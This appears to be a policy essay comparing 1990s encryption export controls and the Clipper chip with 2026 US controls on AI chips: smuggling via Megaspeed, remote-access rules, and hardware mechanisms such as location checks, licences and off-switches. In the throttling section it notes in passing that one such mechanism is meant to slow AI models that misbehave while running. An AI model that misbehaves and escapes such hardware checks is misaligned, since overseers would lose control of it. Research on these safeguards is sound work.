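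Internet commerce made them more determined. A company that had hardly noticed the lack of encryption in its word processor needed encryption to take orders through a website, and the 1995 attack on a Netscape order had shown that exportable encryption was inadequate. The controls had cost American industry little while few customers cared about encryption, but now that many did, each year of delay meant lost sales.

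Open-source software reduced what the government could achieve by controlling companies. Programmers around the world were building operating systems whose source code anyone could change. Diffie and Landau point out that if such a system left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it. The National Research Council had thought that free encryption programs posed little threat to interception because they were not part of the software people used every day, but open source was beginning to make them part of it.

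Companies took their complaints to Congress. The Security and Freedom through Encryption bill would have removed most of the controls, and by 1999 it had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto if every member voted. The Congressional Research Service notes that two of the five committees that approved the bill had rewritten it to allow strict controls. The administration might still have defeated the bill, but it faced a public fight with an industry whose support Vice President Al Gore needed for his presidential campaign. Gore announced the new policy himself. By changing the regulations before the House voted, the administration also kept the power to change them again.

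The lawsuits probably had more influence on the rule for public source code than on the rest of the policy. Bernstein had won in May 1999, and the government feared that the Supreme Court would rule for him too. Exempting public source code resolved much of his complaint. But the court that ruled for him had not decided whether compiled programs were speech, so free-speech law alone gave officials little reason to lift controls on Microsoft's or Netscape's products.

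Foreign competition was still mostly a potential threat when the National Research Council looked for it in 1996. It had become more serious by the end of the decade, and it clearly caused the last step, in 2000, when the United States matched Europe's rules. But it cannot have been the main cause of the September 1999 announcement, which came nine months before the European decision.

Diffie and Landau add two causes inside the government. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build in strong encryption that they could not export. Officials had also begun to justify the controls in public by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, because they could not easily admit to spying on friendly governments. Their proposals came to reflect the needs of the police, who wanted court-ordered access to particular suspects' messages, and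 the intelligence agencies lost some of their enthusiasm.

Of these causes, the growth of Internet commerce best explains why the policy collapsed at the end of the 1990s and not at the beginning, because it gave the companies that still obeyed the controls a strong reason to fight them. The policy did not return after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks later, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

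Diffie and Landau conclude that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption, and succeeded for forty. This may understate how much the controls delayed encryption in the last decade, since their own account shows how well the controls held it back in commercial products during the 1990s. The conclusion is too generous if success means denying other states strong encryption, because the Soviet Union and China had strong ciphers of their own throughout.

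### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

Many programs kept their export-grade ciphers after 2000 so they could still connect to old software. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited the leftover 512-bit public keys. In both, an attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message so that it appeared to ask for an export-grade connection.

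FREAK relied on faults in some browsers, which accepted a 512-bit RSA key even though they had not requested one. Logjam exploited a weakness in the connection protocol itself to attack Diffie-Hellman, another public-key method for agreeing on a session key. By 2015 an attacker could break keys of this length with ordinary rented computers and then read the connection. Users could be vulnerable even if they had modern software with strong ciphers, provided the website still supported the old export option. Browser makers responded by refusing the short keys.

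## AI chips as a point of control today

Nvidia, an American company that designs AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to the results it published in November. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, more than twice the figure of a year earlier. Volunteers spread PGP, but with AI chips the US government is dealing with a listed American company that has a great deal to lose.

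### Who makes an AI server

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make AI chips to their customers' designs. Chip factories depend on lithography machines, which print tiny patterns on silicon wafers (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other equipment for the same factories.

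An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Paktechstan, which published Faisal's report, reported in December 2026 that Amazon was negotiating with Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, to buy memory for its own next AI chip. The brokerage Bernstein expected the price of the newest kind of this memory to triple to $53 a gigabyte, and the price of a rack of Nvidia's latest servers to reach $9.1 million, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*.

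Nobody can enter the AI chip business with a home computer, the way Zimmermann entered encryption. According to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. A newcomer would have to bid against Nvidia for factory space and memory.

Most of these suppliers are outside the United States, but American law covers some of their products. The foreign direct product rule applies American licensing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version for AI chips covers sales to any country. The officials who controlled encryption exports had no rule as strong. Foreign programmers could write encryption software with just a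 published algorithm and a PC, while a foreign chip designer needs a factory full of equipment from a few suppliers.

### An AI server, a cipher chip and a copy of PGP

The Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest product in late 2026, is a cabinet of 72 AI chips that work together as one computer. Officials can count these cabinets, add up their performance and find the buildings that house them. In December 2026, according to a Paktechstan headline, the data-centre company TeraWulf planned to sell $5 billion of bonds to build a data centre in Kentucky for the AI company Anthropic. The site will draw 401 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

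A single server is much easier to hide than a data centre, though it gives the buyer only one server's computing power. American law did not yet require anyone to track a server after export.

| | DES chip, late 1970s | Copy of PGP, 1991 | AI server rack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an official could look for | An electronic part | A file on a disk or a telephone line | A cabinet of 72 chips and its power supply |
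| Cost of one more | The price of a chip | Almost nothing | About $9.1 million, by Bernstein's forecast |
| Who could make one | Chip makers, from a published standard | Anyone with a PC and a copy | A few companies that depend on one another |
| Whom the government could punish | The exporter | The first person to post it, perhaps | The chip designer, server maker and data-centre owner |
| Easiest substitute | A foreign chip, and later a program | Another copy | Older chips, or rented ones |
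| What one smuggled unit supplied | One device | Everyone who wanted it | One rack |

Because of the difference in the last row of the table, partial enforcement is more effective against chips than it was against software. Suppose smugglers try to deliver 1,000 racks to a Chinese company. If officials stop half, the company has half the computing power it wanted and must find another route and more than $4.5 billion to get the rest. Stopping half the copies of PGP at the border would barely have slowed its spread.

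This advantage ends once the racks have trained a model, because people can copy its weights as easily as they copied PGP.

Nvidia is less useful to export-control officials than its size suggests, because it sells much of its hardware through companies that build servers or rent out computing, and so may not know who ends up using a chip. Manufacturers in the 1990s had the same trouble naming the final customer on an encryption licence. In the autumn of 2026, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and officials can easily monitor these few well-known firms. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. That part of the market had almost tripled in a year, and a front company would be much harder to notice there.

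### The rules in December 2026

American policy on AI chips has changed direction several times since the first controls of 2022.

| Date | Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment going to China | In force, with later changes |
| October 2023 | A tighter version, which also covered Chinese companies' operations in other countries | In force, with later changes |
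| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licensing for the whole world, in tiers | Not enforced after May 2025 and mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some chips going to China | In force |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, and for data centres that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November and open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
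| Pending | AI Overwatch Act, Chip Security Act and MATCH Act | Likely to join the annual defence bill, but not yet law |

The rules sort chips by performance, much as officials once sorted ciphers by key length. One measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the original 2022 rule but, according to the National Law Review, kept the strict licensing requirements for all of China.

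Nvidia responded to the limits by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20, as Netscape had offered foreigners a weaker browser. In August 2025 the company hoped to sell up to $5 billion of H20s under licence in a single quarter, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had shipped none to Chinese customers in the previous quarter.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain exports to China with case-by-case review. The government now considers sales of stronger chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind its Blackwell chips. Among other conditions, a seller's shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half its shipments of that product to American users. The exporter must also show that Chinese orders will not take factory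 capacity from chips for Americans, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep banned users from accessing the chips remotely.

Some of these conditions protect American buyers as well as American security. A month earlier, Congress had dropped a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill*, 2025).

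Few H200s reached China even after the change. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported in August that the first shipments made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue. The Chinese business outlet Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported that on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and then its interim chief executive, said the company would stop shipping these licensed products to China.

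These low sales are weak evidence of how well the American controls work. Wccftech noted that the Chinese government had already banned some of the chips Nvidia designed for China, and Kress had told investors that she did not know whether it would let H200s into the country. The National Research Council had the same difficulty explaining the low use of encryption abroad.

### Three bills before Congress

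Congress is considering three bills that would make it harder for a president to loosen the controls again. They cover different stages in the life of a chip:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also let Congress block licences for other advanced chips within 30 days, and has provisions on renting chips in overseas data centres.
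- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

In July 2026 Senator Banks's office posted a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that all three would join the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include them. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, first signalled his support on 3 December. The three measures have a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century,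 but lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the previous one at about the same stage.

### Megaspeed and the missing count

Also on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Scott's committee and acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Huang thought he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025.

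Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rented out computing. Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, as Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, explains. McGuire, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, sets out the company's history:

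1. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block sales of AI chips to Chinese companies operating in other countries.
2. Three weeks later, a holding company that belonged to Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new company in Singapore.
3. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres.
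4. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, which would not have bought four racks at Bernstein's 2026 price. But Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had committed to becoming a major customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips.
5. In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list. Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

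Suppliers could legally ship much of this hardware without a licence because Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper. One of its main suppliers had been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US government's list of restricted companies. American firms can sell chips to Aivres without a licence because the rules do not forbid sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. Encryption law was stricter about transfers to foreigners inside the country.

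Huang told the senators that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that nobody could hold him accountable for what his customers did with their chips. The inquiry is still under way, and investigators have not established what Nvidia knew. McGuire thinks the hearings revealed, at the very least, a massive compliance failure. According to Paktechstan, the Senate has voted to subpoena Howard Lutnick, who became Commerce Secretary in 2025, if he fails to appear at a hearing on 17 December.

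The senators did not learn how many chips had gone to China. McGuire considers this number the most important thing for them to establish, and says Huang could not or would not supply it. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British research institute Chatham House, calls smuggling "reportedly widespread" but doesn't give a figure either.

Sales records cannot show how many chips are diverted to China. In the quarter that Fortune described in August 2025, Nvidia's revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore rose 80 percent to $10.1 billion, while revenue from customers with billing addresses in China fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion. These figures are consistent with large-scale diversion through Singapore, but also with multinationals paying their bills there and running their servers elsewhere.

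McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres. Investigators could then compare those numbers with the chips in the buildings. For example, if suppliers delivered 10,000 chips to a company and inspectors found 7,000, the company would have to account for the other 3,000. Such an audit would take a lot of work, but it is possible, whereas the NSA had no way to count the copies of PGP in use.

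### Renting chips in another country

A company can also use AI chips without owning any. It rents time in a data centre, then sends its data and receives the results, or a finished model, over the Internet. Scott said in his opening statement that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The chips never enter China, so a rule about shipments to China doesn't affect them.

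The November 2026 rule covers this kind of access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for AI, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

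According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre would reach that limit with 750 chips rated at 16,000 TPP each, or about ten racks of 72, and with fewer chips if they were faster.

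The limit applies to the combined TPP of linked data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one site. But the rule seems to leave a gap for unlinked sites. Ten separate data centres of 11 million TPP would each fall under the limit. A customer would find it hard to train one large model across them, but could use them to run copies of a trained one.

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also contains claims about whether earlier rental deals were legal, and the law firm considers those claims open to challenge.

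Its other main change is a licence requirement for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the final user is an American company or belongs to one. If this rule had been in force in 2023, suppliers would have had to name Megaspeed to a licensing officer before shipping anything to it. In this respect the government has moved back towards the old munitions licence.

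Renting out chips is easier to police than selling them in one way, because the data centre's owner keeps the chips and can end a customer's access at any time. Nobody could cut off someone who had a copy of PGP. But a customer that loses access may already have downloaded the models it trained.

### Do the chip controls repeat the encryption mistake?

In *H200*, an essay on the history of American export controls, James Lewis describes a series of technologies in which he believes the United States lost markets without weakening its rivals. After the United States blocked exports of satellites and their parts, the European Union subsidised its own component makers. Foreign manufacturers of satellites and encryption products advertised that American export law did not apply to their goods. After the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own drone industry.

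Lewis argues that American software companies had an early lead in encryption, were losing it to foreign companies until the controls ended in 1999, and then took over the world market. The evidence that they were losing their lead is mixed, because foreign competition became serious only towards the end of the 1990s. The comparison with AI is also weaker than he suggests, because a rival to Nvidia needs factories and memory as well as good designers.

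Lewis's best precedent is the American attempt in the 1990s to control fast computers and their processors with a performance limit called MTOPS. He says it failed because buyers could combine many chips that were each below the limit, and because ordinary chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising the limit to match what foreigners could already get. Both problems could recur with AI chips. The government has already raised the limit in practice by allowing H200s while withholding the next generation. Lewis says American officials hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind in chips but never managed to. The controls also encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which he ranks third in the world by output.

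He concedes that export controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but argues that these effects are too small to give the United States an advantage or make up for the commercial damage. A supporter of the controls would call these effects delay, and could accept much of his history but disagree about how much the delay is worth.

Lewis's alternative is to sell widely and capture the market. In 2026 the United States offered H200s and China took very few, which is a problem for this proposal. It also lends some support to his view that controls push a rival to make its own chips, because a country that expects another ban has a reason to refuse the chips on offer. Another of his examples suggests a middle course. The United States preferred to sell satellite pictures as a service rather than sell the satellites, because this gave it more control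 over who saw what. Renting out computing under supervision would apply the same idea to AI.

Chatham House has a different objection, that chips matter less than they did. It accepts that the controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model, far more cheaply than its American rivals, by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. Chatham House adds that smuggling is profitable and hard to stop, and that countries now compete over how widely they use AI as well as who has the best model.

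DeepSeek's success shows that a company can do a lot with limited hardware, but more hardware may still have helped it. The demand for smuggled and rented chips suggests that Chinese companies still want them badly. Chatham House would keep hardware as a point of control. It recommends three layers: limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on who can run models and at what scale, and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud. Governments would need the chip owners' cooperation to enforce any of these.

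McGuire replies that most of the leaks have identifiable causes. Megaspeed could buy freely because exports to Singapore needed no licence, and now they do. Chinese front companies were able to have AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung because the government was not fully enforcing a rule against it, and the November measure restored that rule. Aivres can still buy chips in the United States, but the government could end that by changing the rules again.

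McGuire's case is reasonable, and the contrast with software supports it, because each fix to the controls reduces the number of chips that get through. But the fixes have been slow. Megaspeed became an Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, and the licence requirement that would have covered it took effect three years later. Without a count of diverted chips, neither McGuire nor his opponents can show whether the remaining leaks are small or large.

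The controls will also last only as long as governments want them to. American software companies eventually turned against the encryption controls, and Nvidia has fought chip controls too. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. For now, though, Nvidia has little need of the Chinese market. It earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the autumn quarter of 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue, while its total sales doubled. Customers elsewhere were buying nearly everything it could supply, so it could usually sell them the chips it could not sell to China. If supply ever catches up with demand, Nvidia will have much more reason to press for access to the Chinese market.

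ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, and McGuire says the MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all the company's deep ultraviolet immersion machines. During negotiations over the bill, lawmakers softened a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so that ASML could keep servicing them if it obtained American permission.

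## Building the control into the chip: Clipper and the proposals for AI hardware

Officials can refuse to license the sale of an AI chip, but once it has gone abroad they have few ways to learn where it is or what its owner does with it. Some researchers and members of Congress want to build controls into the chips, which might report their location or stop working when their permission runs out. The American government tried something similar with encryption in 1993, when it promoted the Clipper chip, which scrambled telephone calls but let the police unscramble them.

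### How Clipper worked

In 1992 AT&T was about to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. The FBI feared that such devices would make wiretaps useless, and the government persuaded AT&T to use a chip with an NSA cipher instead. The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. Nobody had to buy it, and other encryption remained legal in the United States.

The cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, which allowed 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many keys as DES. The NSA kept the cipher secret, and the manufacturer put it in a chip designed to resist reverse engineering. DES had been published, but keeping Skipjack secret would prevent competitors from making compatible products that the police could not read. Five outside cryptographers examined the cipher at the government's invitation and found no weakness, but everyone else had to trust their findings.

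Each chip also had a serial number and a permanent 80-bit key, the unit key. Two government agencies each held one part of this key, *A* at NIST and *B* at the Treasury Department, an arrangement known as key escrow. The unit key was *A* ⊕ *B*, where ⊕ is the addition without carrying that DES also uses. In a four-bit version, if *A* is 1011 and *B* is 0110, the unit key is 1101. A thief who stole only *A* would learn nothing about the unit key, because every possible unit key would still match some value of *B*.

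A wiretap on a call between two Clipper telephones had six steps:

1. The telephones agreed on a session key for that call and began encrypting speech with it.
2. Each chip also transmitted an access field. This contained the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key, and the chip's serial number. The chip encrypted the whole field with another key that all Clipper chips shared.
3. The police intercepted the call. Their equipment held the shared key, so it could open the field and read the serial number, but it could not yet read the session key.
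4. The police sent the serial number to both escrow agencies and certified that they had legal authority for the wiretap.
5. Each agency released its part of the unit key, and the police equipment combined the two.
6. The equipment used the unit key to recover the session key, and the session key to decrypt the conversation.

The unit key never changed, so police who obtained it could also decrypt the same telephone's later calls. The system relied on them to delete the key when the court order expired.

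### Why Clipper found few buyers

Customers could make private calls without giving the government a key, and criminals, whom the police most wanted to hear, had the most reason to do so. PGP was already free for email, and in 1995 Zimmermann released PGPfone, which encrypted conversations between two computers with modems. AT&T's Clipper unit cost more than $1,000.

The administration promised to make Clipper products easy to export, but foreign customers had another reason to refuse them, since American agencies would hold both parts of every key. A German company that bought Clipper would also have been relying on a secret NSA cipher to protect its calls.

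In 1994, soon after NIST made Clipper's system a federal standard, Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories found flaws in the access feature. The flaws meant that police could not count on reading every call the chip encrypted, and the manufacturer could not easily fix chips that people already owned.

The FBI bought about 9,000 of the telephone units to try to start a market, but few private customers bought them. MacSurfer's *Remember the Clipper chip?* dates the end of the project to 1996, the year the administration began offering easier exports to companies that promised key recovery.

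### What a controllable AI chip would do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to enforce AI rules through hardware. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. The table uses these ratings for the first four mechanisms; the fifth was proposed later.

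| Mechanism | What it would check or do | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Whether a chip is where its owner says it is | Near-term in software, and Nvidia has a version in use |
| Renewable licences | Whether an authority has recently approved the chip's use | Near-term with existing security features, but requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
| flexHEG | Whether a company trained or ran a model within agreed rules | Requires R&D |
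| Embedded off-switches | Whether thousands of circuits on the chip each have a valid licence | Requires R&D |
| Adjustable throttling | Slows the chip when a separate system detects a problem | Simulated on one model of chip |

Location verification is the simplest of these proposals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 600 kilometres out and back, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. An answer from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy.

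Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the location accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Beijing, but not always from Malaysia just across the strait.

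A renewable licence would give an authority continuing power over the chip. A security processor on the chip would hold a digital certificate with an expiry date, and if the authority did not renew it, the chip would slow down or stop. In one version Ansari describes, the chip would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel has used a related principle to sell processors with features that customers pay to switch on.

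Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading this check across the whole chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each carry out some simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and each would need its own licence:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
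3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie chose this arrangement because an authority can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip whose location it doesn't know. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

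Each Clipper chip contained a secret cipher and a secret key. The main version of Petrie's block stores only a public key, which can check a licence but cannot create one. The authority would keep the matching secret key, and anyone who stole it could authorise any chip. If the authority lost every copy, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key. Clipper's designers split each key between two agencies for much the same reason, but both agencies belonged to one government.

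Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would check how the owner uses the chip. A second processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, would monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It could count the calculations in a training run and produce a signed record showing that the total stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the model. It could also record which data the developer used, or block work that broke the rules. If someone forced the enclosure open, the processor would erase its secrets and could disable the chip. The designers, whom Ansari quotes, are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect to compromise on security in early versions. A high standard of physical protection could take several years.

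Throttling would slow a chip by degrees. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and restricted its memory system in different ways. The strongest restrictions cut performance by about 80 percent. Shrinking the chip's shared cache, a store of recently used data, slowed the model's reading of a prompt but had almost no effect on its writing of the answer. Making the cache slower to respond mainly slowed the writing. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. Ma and Forzani designed the system for AI models that misbehave while running, rather than for smuggled chips, and left detecting the misbehaviour to others.

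Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight plans for international agreements on AI and found kill switches in four and renewable licences in three. But Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop circuits that count calculations, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, the circuits would be widely deployed by late 2031 at the earliest and 2034 at the latest.

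### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Congress is considering a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As of 5 December 2026, it was still awaiting passage with the annual defence bill.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to help officials verify whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, reads the bill as letting the department choose any one of these, so it could satisfy the law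 without putting anything into the chip. Rehman also thinks a year is too long and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice.

The text also limits the department to techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law. That would leave out flexHEG and embedded off-switches, at least at first.

The industry has disagreed about whether even location checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the interview, adds that the representatives never put this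 in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia largely settled the question on 30 November, when it announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their signals. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

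Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that is only about 0.5% of the worldwide total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It also works only where customers run it. Investigators could use it to check a cooperative cloud company's stock, but it would not by itself show where a missing chip had gone.

### Could buyers switch, as Clipper's did?

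Clipper's greatest weakness was that anyone who disliked it could install encryption software on a computer they already owned. This weakness doesn't apply to AI hardware for now, because an AI developer whose chips stop working can't replace them with software that itself needs thousands of chips to run.

Clipper was also voluntary, whereas an export licence can make a tracking feature a condition of sale. While demand for Nvidia's chips is so high, a cloud company that refuses the condition will have trouble finding as many comparable chips elsewhere.

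But buyers have two other ways to avoid the controls. They can use existing chips, which have no off-switches and to which nobody can add circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. These will lose value as faster chips appear, but they could remain useful for years. Buyers can also turn to a maker that does not build in the controls, such as a Chinese one, if it can supply enough chips.

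American officials would therefore have to consider how much each control would encourage buyers to leave. A location check reveals little beyond what a data centre's owner could safely tell an auditor. An off-switch would be more useful against a smuggler, but it would also let a foreign authority shut the data centre down, and a bank or ministry that relied on the centre would have good reason to object. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disablement, and rates such a switch as politically speculative even though engineers could probably build it.

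### Nvidia's and Beijing's objections

Nvidia has used Clipper as an argument against hardware controls. Its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in way to disable a chip creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and that Clipper's government access had undermined users' confidence. Some supporters of kill switches had compared them to the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone. Nvidia replied that the phone feature is optional software that the user controls.

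CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, answers in its publication *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids what Nvidia objects to. The bill's text says it may not be read as requiring kill switches or backdoors. The group rejects the comparison with Clipper and says that companies would hold the location data, not the government. Other supporters think tracking would benefit honest buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that owners could use it to prove they had not diverted their chips, which would reduce the cost of complying with export rules.

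These replies are convincing for the Act, but they do not address Nvidia's objection to licences and off-switches, which are meant to disable chips. Nvidia's position has also shifted. Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for smaller foreign cloud companies, though it is still software and the announcement gave it no ability to turn off a chip.

The Chinese government raised its concerns before Congress had passed any of the three chip bills. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report of the regulator's statement, which said that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the claim. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply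 chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the government also condemned the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill.

Beijing's accusation is weak evidence that the H20 had such features, since Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and may have made the accusation partly for that reason. But the history of encryption gives any foreign government reason to be suspicious. Crypto AG's customers kept buying its weakened machines because they did not know about the weakness, whereas Clipper's potential buyers knew the government would have access and stayed away. American lawmakers are debating controls on AI chips in public, so foreign buyers will know about them too. A clause that forbids kill switches may reassure an American company, but a Chinese company knows that Congress could remove the clause.

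The flexHEG researchers have tried hardest to address this distrust. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed that the mechanism should be "fully open source and auditable", whereas Clipper's cipher was secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that publication might not be enough, because a designer can hide a subtle weakness even in a published design. They mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA did this with DES.

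They suggest that countries that cannot agree on one design use two. Each bloc would design and make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. If either bloc tried to use a hidden weakness in its own processor, the other bloc's processor would expose it. The second processor might raise the added cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the price of a chip.

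Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000 devices and someone had altered 1,000 devices, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered device (1 − 0.999^1,000).

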